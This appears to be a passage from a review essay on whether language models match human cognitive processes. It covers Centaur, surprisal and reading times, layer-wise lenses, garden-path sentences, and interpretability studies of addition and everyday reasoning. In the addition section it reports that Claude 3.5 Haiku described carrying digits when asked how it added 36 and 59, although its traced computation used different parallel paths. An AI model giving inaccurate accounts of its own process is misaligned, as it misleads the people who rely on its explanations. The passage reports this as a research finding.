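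Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, reply that this is the same success counted twice. Entropy is calculated from the choice probabilities, so a model that gets people's choice probabilities right also gets the entropies right, and Hick's law then predicts response times from those entropies. The objection is sound, because any two processes that produce the same choice probabilities get the same score on this test. Sternberg's response times were informative because they distinguished between two ways of searching a list.

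The claim about the brain comes mainly from 94 people who played the two-step task in a scanner. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict activity in each region of each person's brain, and tested the predictions on scans they had held back. Centaur's activity consistently gave better predictions than Llama's. Da Pelo and colleagues put its highest correlation at about 0.37. In a second test, with five people reading sentences, the advantage over Llama was only 0.007.

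The brain scans most clearly support the idea that Centaur is good at predicting choices. It best predicted activity in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants were pressing buttons with their right hands. Binz and colleagues mention this explanation. But Centaur also did better than Llama in the nucleus accumbens, where the original study had found a response to unexpected rewards, so button presses may not explain all of the results.

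Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that such correlations are easy to obtain. They asked general-purpose models to give activity levels for 14 brain regions, and the answers correlated with the human scans at up to 0.93. However, their prompt included an example of a typical pattern across the regions, and they acknowledge that the models may have largely copied it. Copying a fixed pattern would not have helped in the original analysis, which predicted how activity changed within each region.

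### When agreement is the training target

Da Pelo and colleagues mainly argue that Centaur should be expected to agree with people whether or not it shares human mechanisms, because its training rewarded agreement with human choices. This argument does not depend on the scans. They call inferring a human mechanism from human-level performance an "ascription fallacy".

They support this with a weaker experiment, in which five general-purpose models received extra information about the two-step task. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, not far from Centaur's 0.51. But the extra information included which aliens would hand over treasure on the current trial. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed it, the two models they retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 that guessing would give. So they did not show that ordinary models predict people nearly as well as Centaur.

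Da Pelo and colleagues also checked Centaur against four features of the human process in the two-step task and credited it with only one, keeping earlier events available. They judged that it lacked limited memory, step-by-step learning from feedback, and planning with knowledge of where the ships usually fly. The verdict on planning is premature because it relies on the design having no explicit table of flight probabilities. A network might compute something equivalent, and finding out would require interventions on its internal activity.

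The general argument holds despite these problems, and invented numbers show how much training matters. Suppose a model that shares the human process has a 90% chance of matching people on a test, and a model with a different process has a 30% chance. Someone who was 20% confident that a model shared the process should become about 43% confident after seeing it match. If developers then train both kinds of model on millions of human choices, and their chances of matching rise to 95% and 90%, the same result should raise that person's confidence from 20% to only about 21%.

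A model trained on human choices can learn to match them even if it uses a different process from people, so a match is only weak evidence of a shared process. The same problem arises when companies train models to correct published failures, or when laboratories keep only the models that pass the standard tests. Training on human choices does not make a shared process less likely, and following the human steps may even be a good way to predict what people do.

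A match with human choices is stronger evidence of a humanlike process when the test is further from the training data. Testing new participants in a familiar experiment is a weak test of process. The magic carpet version is only slightly better, because it changes the story but keeps the logic of the game. Logical reasoning and card sorting are further from the training data. Centaur did better than Llama in logical reasoning but worse than a specialised model in card sorting.

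A test can still give strong evidence about whether a model shares a human process if imitation would lead to a different answer and the model could not have learned the human answer from its training data. To build such a test around human memory limits, researchers could invent a new kind of distraction, measure how much it reduces people's planning in the two-step task, and then present the same distraction to Centaur. A distraction from published experiments would be less informative, because Llama's training data may describe its effects.

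### From a good prediction to a simpler theory

*A model without a theory* argues that even if Centaur behaved like a person under every manipulation, it would be unclear what anyone had learned, because successfully predicting behavior does not explain it. Binz and colleagues partly answer this objection with a case study in which Centaur helped them find a simpler model.

Binz and colleagues chose an experiment in which people saw two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated as good (1) or bad (0). They gave the data to a version of DeepSeek's R1, which generated the rule that people pick the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as an equation, this rule scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for adjustable values (lower is better). Centaur scored 72.5, so the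 choices contained some pattern that the rule missed.

To find it, the researchers looked at the ten choices where Centaur's predictions were furthest ahead of the rule's. In all ten, the person had picked the product with fewer good ratings but with the support of a more reliable expert. So they replaced the strict rule with a blend:

score = σ × T + (1 − σ) × E

E is the number of good ratings. T is their weighted sum, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 from the most to the least reliable expert, so the most reliable expert outweighs the other three together. σ is between 0 and 1 and can differ from person to person. Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable experts like product B. The strict rule picks B by two ratings to one. With σ at 0.7, A scores 1 and B about 0.86, so the person is somewhat more likely to pick A. The blended model scored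 71.7, about as good as Centaur, and anyone can read how it works.

Centaur showed which choices were predictable. To explain those choices, people then had to examine them and find what they had in common.

The simpler model still does not identify the human process. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two rules of thumb rather than adding up weighted ratings. But their blend of two sums is itself a weighted sum, with weights of 1, 1 − σ/2, 1 − 3σ/4 and 1 − 7σ/8 for the four experts. Someone who mixed the two rules would make the same choices as someone who added up ratings with these weights, much as Flanagan's two programs print the same numbers. The case study shows that these adjustable weights fit better than the fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the weighted-sum model that Binz and colleagues rejected.

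In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) used Centaur in place of human participants. Three of them had worked on Centaur, and Strittmatter had co-written the critique by Namazova and colleagues. Their system of AI agents proposed theories of how people choose between products, designed experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments on Centaur and rewrote whichever theory did worse. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people.

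The better theory predicted the share of people choosing each product with a typical error of about 14 percentage points. The two textbook rules that the system had started from were off by about 33 and 40 points, but they are easy to beat because both ignore the size of the difference between two ratings. More impressively, the theory came close to those the same system had found using human participants, which had the advantage of coming from those same ten experiments and were still off by about 13 points.

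Jagadish and colleagues accept the critics' point that Centaur departs from human behaviour in places, but argue that a simulator used in this way only has to be right about the differences between the competing theories. They also chose favourable conditions, with a task close to one in Psych-101, no feedback to participants, and each choice independent of the last. They warn that Centaur's errors could still produce a theory that describes Centaur instead of people, which only human data would reveal. They recommend switching to human participants when the theories start to make similar predictions or the experiments move away from what Centaur was trained on.

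## Matching the effort of human reading

A reading experiment records how long a person's eyes stayed on each word, or how long the person waited before pressing a key to see the next one. These times show where reading was hard, so they are closer to evidence about process than answers marked right or wrong are. Sternberg's response times similarly helped to show how people search a remembered list.

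A long pause on a word shows that some process took time, but not which one. Language models have no equivalent pause, since a standard model does about the same amount of computing for every token, however unexpected. Researchers therefore compare human reading times with a model's probabilities, which requires a theory that connects the two.

### From probabilities to reading times

The usual account of reading effort is *surprisal theory*, proposed by John Hale in 2001 and developed by Roger Levy in 2008, which holds that a word takes more effort to process the higher its surprisal. A word with a probability of 1/8 (3 bits of surprisal) should therefore take more effort than one with a probability of 1/2 (1 bit). If readers slowed down by a hypothetical 4 milliseconds per bit, they would spend 8 milliseconds longer on the first word than on the second.

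People also read long and rare words more slowly, so researchers fit two regressions to the same reading times. One predicts the times from features such as word length and frequency, and the other adds surprisal. Each regression gives a likelihood to the times that people actually took, and the score is the difference:

ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without surprisal

A higher score means the model's surprisal is more useful for predicting reading times. With natural logarithms, a gain of 0.01 per word means adding surprisal raised the likelihood of the observed times by about 1% per word. Over 1,000 words, this small gain compounds to a factor of about 22,000.

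The objection that Da Pelo and colleagues raised about Centaur's response times applies here too, since any two systems that compute the same probabilities will predict the same reading times. A high ΔLL is evidence that a model assigns high probability to roughly the words that people expect. To learn more about the process from reading times, researchers have to study the variation that the probabilities do not explain.

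### Larger models, worse fits

Early studies found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the better its surprisal fitted reading times. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse among larger models. They tested 17 models from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories a word at a time, and from ten people who read newspaper editorials while a device tracked their eyes. In every family and on both datasets, each increase in model size made the fit worse.

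The larger models predicted reading times worst for names, and also did badly on other nouns and on adjectives. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1, so the regression predicts that people will read the name quickly. But people tend to slow down on names. For the groups of words that contributed most to the poor predictions, average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower in the largest models than in the smallest, which corresponds to more than four times the probability.

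This also made the predictions for some other words worse. Because the larger models' surprisals are lower overall, the regression assigns more milliseconds to each bit. But words like "and" and "would" have about the same surprisal in models of all sizes, so the regressions based on larger models predict reading times for them that are too long.

Oh and Schuler suggest that larger models have memorised more of their training text and so make predictions no person could. Other researchers had found that the larger GPT-Neo models reproduce more training text word for word. Models in the same family train on largely the same text, so they would differ in how much of it they retain. The error analysis shows which words the larger models predict too well, but memorisation is still an inferred cause.

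The story data, from a collection called Natural Stories, also contained a mistake. Its maintainers announced in May 2025 that the reading times were misaligned with the text by one word. This mistake does not affect the result for the newspaper editorials. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, used the corrected version along with seven other datasets. Surprisal became less useful as models grew in 18 of 24 combinations of model family and dataset, so the trend still appears with the corrected data, but with exceptions.

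### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) that earlier researchers judged large models too harshly because they looked only at the final output. These models are stacks of layers, with 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 48 in the largest. Each layer takes a list of numbers that represents the text so far, changes it and passes it on. After the last layer, an output step turns the list into a score for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

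A researcher can take the list from a middle layer and apply the output step to it, skipping the remaining layers. This *logit lens* shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The middle layers may hold information in a somewhat different format from the last one, so a refined version, the *tuned lens*, first applies a correction to each layer's list. Its developers train the correction to bring each layer's prediction close to the model's final prediction, without using human data.

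Kuribayashi and colleagues calculated surprisal at every layer of models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The table gives some of their logit-lens scores, averaged over models and multiplied by 1,000. In the maze task, a person chooses which of two words continues the sentence. The N400 is a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
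|---|---|---|---|
| First look at a word (newspaper editorials) | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| Key presses (Natural Stories) | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Maze task (Natural Stories) | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| N400 (one of several datasets) | 0.9 | 9.9 | 27.7 |

Fast responses, such as a first look at a word, generally matched earlier layers, and slower ones, such as choices in the maze task, matched later layers. When the researchers scored each model by its best layer instead of its last, larger models generally fitted at least as well as smaller ones. They concluded that earlier work had underestimated how humanlike large models are.

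On the Natural Stories maze data, however, larger models fitted worse even at their best layer, and they also did so in several of the 13 languages in a further test. The link between fast measures and early layers did not hold clearly when the researchers added less common measures, such as the time people spend on a word when they return to it.

The conclusion also depends on why the early layers fit reading times. Their surprisal resembles that of a *bigram* model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that people, too, make limited use of context because their working memory is limited. That is plausible, but a table of word pairs also makes limited use of context, and few people would call it humanlike. The regressions controlled for word length and frequency but not for bigram probability, so they don't show that an early layer predicts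 reading times better than such a table would.

### Choosing the layer in advance

Riccio and Maturo point out two weaknesses in the layer comparison. The researchers chose the best layer separately for each dataset and measure, and they scored the regressions on the data used to fit them. Both choices tend to make a fit look better than it is. Choosing the best layer may also favour large models, because the largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and the smallest has only 12. Even if the layers' scores differed only by chance, the best of 48 would usually be higher than the best of 12.

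However, luck in choosing a layer is unlikely to explain the whole result. Kuribayashi and colleagues counted how many internal layers beat the best last-layer score of any model in the same family. Across five sets of reading times, typically about 80% of the internal layers did so in models with at least a billion parameters.

A fairer test is to choose the layer on some texts and score it on others. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, did this with 12 newer models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They used data from people who read 12 short texts in English, their second language. They chose a layer using 11 texts, tested it on the twelfth, and repeated this for each text. The chosen layer generally still beat the final one, but surprisal improved the predictions only slightly.

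Their results also support the idea that slower measures match deeper layers. Total time on a word, which includes later returns to it, matched deeper layers than the first look did. This held in all 12 models for readers with large English vocabularies and in ten of the 12 for readers with small ones. Other factors also affect which layer matches. In ten models, first-look times matched deeper layers for readers with small vocabularies than for readers with large ones. Hayakawa and Saggion also cite a 2026 follow-up by Kuribayashi and others, which found that deeper layers do better where the grammar is difficult. A given layer therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed moment in human reading.

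### Where in the network a word is resolved

Instead of choosing one layer for a whole dataset, Riccio and Maturo measured how each word's surprisal changes from layer to layer. Their *resolution depth*, D, is the average position of these changes, with larger changes counting for more:

D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

Here sᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer i, s₀ is its surprisal before the first layer, and vᵢ is the midpoint of the step from layer i−1 to layer i, as a fraction of the network's depth. In a network with four layers, the midpoints are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. Suppose one word's surprisal starts at 12 bits and is 4, 3, 3 and 3 after the four layers, while another's starts at 12 and is 12, 12, 11 and 3. Both words end at 3 bits, but the first has a D of 0.15 and the second a D of 0.85.

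The researchers tested whether people read the second word more slowly, even though its final surprisal is the same. They used ten models and eight datasets with nearly 82,000 words, and scored every regression on texts they had not used to fit it. Their baseline already included final surprisal, bigram surprisal and the best single middle layer, so it addressed both of their objections to the earlier study. Adding D for the current and previous words improved the log-likelihood by 0.00026 per word. As expected, reading was slower for words that the models resolved late.

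This gain is about 2% of what surprisal contributes. For GPT-2 it came almost entirely from one dataset, and for Pythia mostly from another. When the researchers gave the datasets roughly equal weight instead of letting the large ones dominate, the average gain was 0.00007, too small to distinguish from zero. Shuffling the order of the layers removed the gain, and untrained networks did not produce it, which suggests that the order of the changes carries some information. But the measure relies on published tuned lenses that the lens's developers have since described as severely undertrained.

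The measure is interesting despite its small effect because it tests for differences in human effort that final probabilities do not explain, which a process match would require. Riccio and Maturo offer two explanations. People may need more time for words that take more computation to predict, which would be a similarity between the human and model processes. Or human expectations may lie somewhere between the predictions of the different layers, so that D merely corrects the estimate of how surprised people were. They say an experiment to decide between these would have to vary the amount of computation a prediction needs while keeping the word's probability the same.

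### Sentences that send readers back

Some sentences, called *garden path* sentences, initially lead readers to a wrong interpretation. In "The suspect showed the file deserves further investigation", most people first take the file to be what the suspect showed, and have to revise this when they reach "deserves". Adding "that" after "showed" prevents the mistake. According to surprisal theory, this sentence is hard to read because "deserves" is unexpected. A rival view is that readers also have to do extra work to repair the structure they have built.

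In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read such difficult sentences. They also calculated surprisal in 409 ways, using models of many sizes and designs. For each set of surprisals, they estimated from ordinary sentences how reading times depend on surprisal, then used that relation to predict reading times for the difficult sentences. If surprisal explains all the difficulty, the same relation should hold for both kinds of sentence.

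The table shows how much the ambiguity changed reading at the word that resolves it, averaged over three kinds of garden path sentence.

| Effect of the ambiguity | People | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word when the reader then moves on | +17 ms | +12 ms |
| How often the reader goes back | +92% | +8% |
| Time to get past the word when the reader goes back first | +313 ms | +29 ms |

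When readers continued forward, surprisal predicted about the right amount of slowing. The estimate of human slowing is uncertain, with an interval from 6 to 27 milliseconds, and in one kind of sentence the slowing on the following word was three times what GPT-2 predicted. But when readers went back to reread from the word after the resolving one, the ambiguity added 584 milliseconds to the time they took to get past that word, about 20 times the largest model prediction.

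The assumption that each bit of surprisal adds the same number of milliseconds might have been at fault. Timkey and colleagues tested this by comparing words with similar surprisal in the two kinds of sentence. When readers went back to earlier words after a word with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, they took about 800 milliseconds to get past the following word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden path sentences. No rule that predicts reading time from surprisal alone can give such different times for the same surprisal.

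Models with more parameters and more training predicted smaller garden path effects, so they were further from people. Models with limited memory did no better, and neither did models that build an explicit sentence structure. Timkey and colleagues did not test middle layers, but they expect early layers to improve the fit for forward reading without closing the gap for rereading. That is a reasonable guess, since they calculate that even the low end of the human effect would require "deserves" to be about 34 bits more surprising in the ambiguous sentence. The highest surprisal that the same model assigned to any word in their materials was 25 bits.

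These results suggest that difficulty in reading has at least two sources. Models' predictions are close enough to human expectations to estimate the difficulty of an unexpected word, but surprisal leaves out most of the difficulty of recovering from a wrong interpretation. A model may still revise its interpretation internally, but any such revision isn't reflected in the probability of the word.

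### Similar fits from different computations

In *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) argue that even a successful fit explains little about how people read, because models that work in different ways can fit about equally well. They compared small versions of GPT-2 and Pythia with RoBERTa, a model that learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Their human data were the words people chose to complete 3,085 sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", rather than reading times. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92, while the highest correlation between any model and people was 0.45, for Pythia's last layer.

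The three models seemed to reach their predictions differently. Under the logit lens, the probability of the likely words rose gradually across Pythia's layers, but jumped between the last two layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For a sentence about Easter Island, the top predictions at an early layer of Pythia were mostly strings of brackets, whereas those at the first layer of GPT-2 already included common words such as "the" and "a".

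The logit lens may exaggerate these differences. GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers for input and output tokens, while Pythia uses two separate tables. Pythia's early layers may therefore hold information in a format that the output step can't decode, which Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think explains the brackets. A tuned lens would have made the comparison fairer, but it would still show only what information can be read from a layer. Testing whether the model's answer depends on that information requires an intervention.

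Their general point, which does not depend on the lens, is that two models that compute their predictions differently at some level of detail cannot both match the human process at that level, even if both fit human data equally well.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also see the Natural Stories mistake as a warning. Surprisal had seemed to predict the effort of reading each word in that collection, even though the reading times belonged to a neighbouring word. They think researchers should ask why the theory had appeared to work, as well as rerun the analyses. Part of the reason may be that difficulty with one word often slows people down on the next, so a word's surprisal can also be related to the reading times of its neighbours.

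They also criticise the practice of testing dozens or hundreds of models as if they were interchangeable, and cite Timkey and colleagues as an example. The criticism is fair when researchers treat the best-fitting model as a model of the mind, because when many different computations fit the data, the fit can't identify which of them people use. It has less force against the rereading result, where 409 sets of surprisals from very different models all fail in the same way. The fault there probably lies in the assumption they share, that surprisal accounts for all of the effort.

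## Matching the mechanism behind the answers

Models that compute their predictions differently can fit human data about equally well, so a good fit doesn't show whether any of them works as people do. To find out more, researchers have to examine how a model computes its answers. They can do this far more freely with a model than with a person, because they can record every number it computes, change some of the numbers and run it again. The results can support a claim that the model and people share a mechanism only if the claim is specific enough that results could contradict it.

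### What a claim of shared mechanism has to specify

A claim such as "this model adds as people do" has to specify the level of detail at which the processes match. The version of the hypothetical Model D that never dropped a carry matched people in the order of its steps but not in its errors. Another model might work out the ones and the tens separately, as people do, without carrying at all.

Anyone who claims that a model matches the human process also has to specify which states in the model correspond to which states in people. If a model carries when it adds, for example, some part of its activity must act as the carried 1, appearing when the ones add up to more than 9 and raising the tens digit by one. The claim requires evidence that the model has such a state and that people have a corresponding one. The evidence about people is usually harder to get.

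Finally, researchers making the claim have to state how they ran the model. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal step as many times as a researcher chooses before it answers. In one test, it had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the (blank) were too big. With few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and with more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". A finding about how this model answers after a few repetitions may not hold after dozens.

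### Reading, comparing and changing internal states

The weakest of the main tools is the *probe*, a simple statistical model that predicts a piece of information from a network's activity. To look for carrying, a researcher could record a model's activity on thousands of sums and fit a probe to predict from that activity whether each sum needs a carry. If the probe also works on sums left out of the fitting, the activity contains that information.

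However, the model may not use a feature that a probe can decode. A listener can roughly judge a car's speed from its noise, but muffling the noise does not slow the car. Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers can decode a feature that contributes little to what a network does, and may then project human categories onto the model. A powerful probe could even itself compute from the digits whether a sum needs a carry.

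Comparing representations gives somewhat better evidence, because it concerns how a system groups many inputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They broke its activity down into *features*, patterns that often respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic. They gave it paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, and measured overlap as the number of features active for both a paragraph and its translation, divided by the number active for either. Translations shared more features than unrelated paragraphs did, and the difference was larger in the middle layers than in the first and last ones. This suggests that the middle layers represent content in a way that depends less on language.

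A person and a model have no common list of features to count, so researchers can test whether both treat the same items as similar, or whether the activity of one predicts the activity of the other. Binz and colleagues did the latter with Centaur and brain scans. A good result shows that their internal states carry related information, but the person and the model may still use that information differently.

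The strongest tool is an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing a model's internal activity to see what its answers depend on. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the need for interventions using a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, another Anthropic model. The feature responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it was strongest only when the bridge was present. These responses left open whether the feature affected the model's answers or was only a by-product. When the researchers fixed its activity at ten times the normal maximum, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge and described itself as the bridge. Such a large change shows how the feature can affect the answers, but it shows less about what the feature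 does at ordinary strength.

Swapping features can test a more precise prediction. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that it had first identified the state, so they suppressed the features for Texas and activated the features for California, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model might have stopped it from answering "Austin", but would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. The model also used a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the one through Texas.

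### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used similar methods to find out how the model adds two-digit numbers. They built a more readable copy of the model from 30 million features, traced which features influenced which others, and tested the result by intervening on the original model.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path used the rough size of the two numbers to estimate a total near 92. Another used only the last digits, with features representing the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

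The model does not need to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 to the tens because it estimates the total from the whole numbers, including their ones digits.

The features for last digits also work outside plain sums. They were active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, which can be found by adding 36 to the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if these features set the last digit. Tests on the original sum gave mixed results. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. Suppressing those for the 9 changed it to 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given a number ending in 2.

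When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced the features behind the 95 in that conversation too, and found the same parallel paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them differently. So its answer and explanation both matched what a person might say, but its process did not match the explanation.

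This finding applies to a sum that the model answered in one word. If a model writes out each column, the digits it has written become part of its input, and it may really carry digits from one column to the next.

How far the model matches column addition depends on which parts of the process a claim includes.

| Part of the process | Column addition | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Uses memorised one-digit sums | yes | yes |
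| Works out the last digit separately | yes | yes |
| Estimates the size of the total | no | yes |
| Passes a 1 from the ones to the tens | yes | none found |
| Works from right to left | yes | no |

The interventions are good evidence that the two paths exist, but they can't rule out a minor carrying mechanism that the method missed. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

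Errors could provide a further test. Someone who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 answers 85. If the model's paths work as simply as described, underestimating the sum would also produce 85, but overestimating it would produce 105, which forgetting to carry cannot produce. With enough such errors, even someone who saw only the answers could distinguish the two processes.

### How people add

The table compares the model with a method that people learn at school, but people also add in other ways. A review of eye-tracking studies, *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, reports that people of all ages use a mix of counting, transforming the problem and retrieving the answer from memory. *Decade effects in mental addition* describes a common transformation, which is to add 6 and 7 by going from 6 to 10 and then adding the remaining 3. For multiplication, *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network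 in the solution of complex multiplication problems* lists six possible strategies, including working out 4 × 19 as 4 × 20 minus 4. This strategy uses an approximation, as the model's method does, but the person then corrects it in a separate step.

A model can match one human method and fail to match another, which is a reason not to speak of "the human process" as if there were only one. Researchers can still compare a model with a particular method, or with people who use it.

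A more serious problem is how researchers know which strategy a person used. In *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, each participant solved 48 sums and answered "How did you solve the problem?" after each one. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered almost the same question wrongly. People may be better than the model at reporting their own methods, but a fair comparison also needs other evidence, such as response times. *Looking into the Calculating Mind* reports that people take longer over sums that require carrying, such as 47 + 28, as one would expect if carrying is an extra step.

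Many human processes are less well understood than addition, which limits how strong a claim of process matching can be, but some claims can still be tested. Sternberg's experiment could show that people search a whole remembered list without showing how the brain stores it. Similarly, a researcher can compare a model with people on one established feature of a process and make no claim about the rest.

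### Everyday reasoning in people and 46 models

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan compared people and models on one such feature: how much their reasoning depends on details that should make no difference. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday causes and effects. Each participant answered 55 of the 433 problems, which covered 11 categories, by choosing between two ways of filling in a blank.

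In one problem, a painting is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. The painting is still north of Ali, since turning changes only the direction Ali faces, but many people choose "south". They do slightly better when the object is a distant city, which should make no difference. In another, a drink or a dish is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The drink or dish should get colder, because it is not on the stove. When it was coffee, 79% of people answered correctly, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

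People answered 71% of the main set correctly, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Gemma-4-12b, a smaller open-weight model from Google, predicted people's answers best, though it scored only 61%. Studdiford and Lupyan grouped the problems by category and by whether they asked for a cause or an effect, then measured how strongly gemma-4-12b preferred the right option in each group. Across the 22 groups, the strength of this preference correlated with human accuracy at 0.89.

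The correlations between single problems within a group were only moderate, but in 15 of the 22 groups they were near the human ceiling, meaning that Gemma's answers matched an individual participant's about as well as the participants' average did.

The two most accurate models fitted people less well, at least partly because they made few of the same errors. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 tended to write longer reasoning on the problems that people found hard. This is evidence that the model and people find the same problems hard, but not that they solve them in the same way.

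The human errors were not just lapses of attention. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and later repeated the questions participants had got wrong. Participants' scores on the first and second attempts correlated at 0.60, and some people defended their wrong answers in writing.

### Separating content from structure inside a model

Studdiford and Lupyan then asked what produced the humanlike pattern of answers in the models. They looked at *attention heads*, the components that move information from earlier words to later ones. (The paper also calls them neurons, although each head is a much larger unit.)

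For each problem, the researchers wrote three versions that changed only the content, for example by replacing the painting with a vase, so the correct answer stayed the same. They wrote three more that changed the structure, for example by replacing "in front of" with "behind", so the correct answer changed too. Using a method called *patching*, they could then replace a head's activity on the original problem with its activity on an altered version, leave everything else in place, and measure how much the model's answer changed.

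The measure was the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the incorrect one, before the scores become probabilities. Suppose this difference is 4 on the original problem. Replacing one head's activity with its activity from the vase version lowers the difference to 1, while using its activity from the "behind" version lowers it only to 3.5. Changing the content moved the difference by 3 and changing the structure moved it by 0.5, so the head is *content-sensitive*. A head with the opposite pattern is *structure-sensitive*. The researchers averaged each head's content and structure effects over all the problems and ranked the heads by the difference between the two averages. To save computing time, they estimated each effect from the head's direct contribution to the output. This ignores effects that pass through later components, but they report that similar estimates agreed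 closely with the results of removing heads.

The first evidence about people came from probes, which showed that activity in the most content-sensitive heads was a better predictor of which new problems people would get right than activity in the most structure-sensitive heads. In Gemma, it typically explained 6 to 11 percentage points more of the variance in human accuracy. This advantage shrank to between 0.3 and 5 points after the researchers controlled for problem type and simple word statistics.

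They then removed heads by setting each head's output to zero. Gemma's match with people worsened quickly when they removed the most content-sensitive heads. The correlation with human accuracy was about 0.2 lower than when they removed the same number of structure-sensitive or randomly chosen heads. Across 15 models, the gap was between 0.12 and 0.14. The models contained information about the structure of the problems, but their resemblance to people depended less on it than on content.

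Removing the content-sensitive heads may also have damaged the models more generally. Averaged over the 15 models, it lowered accuracy more than the other removals did. These heads tend to be in earlier layers, where a change can affect everything that follows, and the researchers don't say that they chose the random heads from the same layers. A better control would remove random heads from the same layers as the content-sensitive ones, or compare removals that reduce accuracy equally.

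The researchers repeated the analysis on 96 problems in six scenarios, such as the one with the stove. Within each scenario the problems differed only in one object, and the content-sensitive heads again mattered most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a head that responds only to structure would respond identically to coffee and stew and so could not explain why people or models treat them differently. The main set is a fairer test because its problems differ in both content and structure.

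Swapping the content-sensitive heads' activity would be more convincing than removing it. Researchers could give a model the coffee problem, replace those heads' activity with their activity from the stew problem, and see whether the model's answer moves towards "warmer". If such swaps reproduced the differences people show between objects, general damage to the model would be an unlikely explanation.

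### From the models' mechanism to people's

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching when they reason about everyday causes. On this view, the whole situation, including its irrelevant details, brings an answer to mind. But Studdiford and Lupyan manipulated only the models' mechanism and acknowledge that they could not directly probe human representations. They infer their conclusion about people from the similarity between human and model errors.

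The inference has some force because the errors are systematic and often surprising. But people's errors could have other explanations. People may understand the situation abstractly but fail to apply that understanding when they are short of time or attention, a possibility the paper discusses. They may also assume that a story mentions the stove for a reason and, since people usually heat stew on a stove, infer that Ali is heating the stew. The same inference is less natural for coffee. The models may simply have learned the resulting answers from people's writing.

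To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to vary the conditions for people too. They could give some participants more time, or tell them that the story may mention irrelevant objects. These changes should largely remove people's trouble with stew if it comes mainly from haste or from an assumption about the story, but more of it should remain if it comes from their ordinary way of reasoning about causes. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can notice such errors when they step back, so some improvement would be compatible with their view.

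The paper's claims are more moderate than its title may suggest. Studdiford and Lupyan do not deny that people or language models have abstract models of the world. They also say they cannot tell how the most accurate language models reason, because they could not inspect those models.

### Choosing the level of detail

A critic might say that a researcher can get any result from process matching by making the comparison too fine or too coarse. If the definition of a human ability includes the brain cells that produce it, no language model can have the ability. Millière and Rathkopf object that this definition rules models out by logic, when researchers should find out by experiment whether a model has the ability. They recommend comparing algorithms and ignoring the physical material that runs them.

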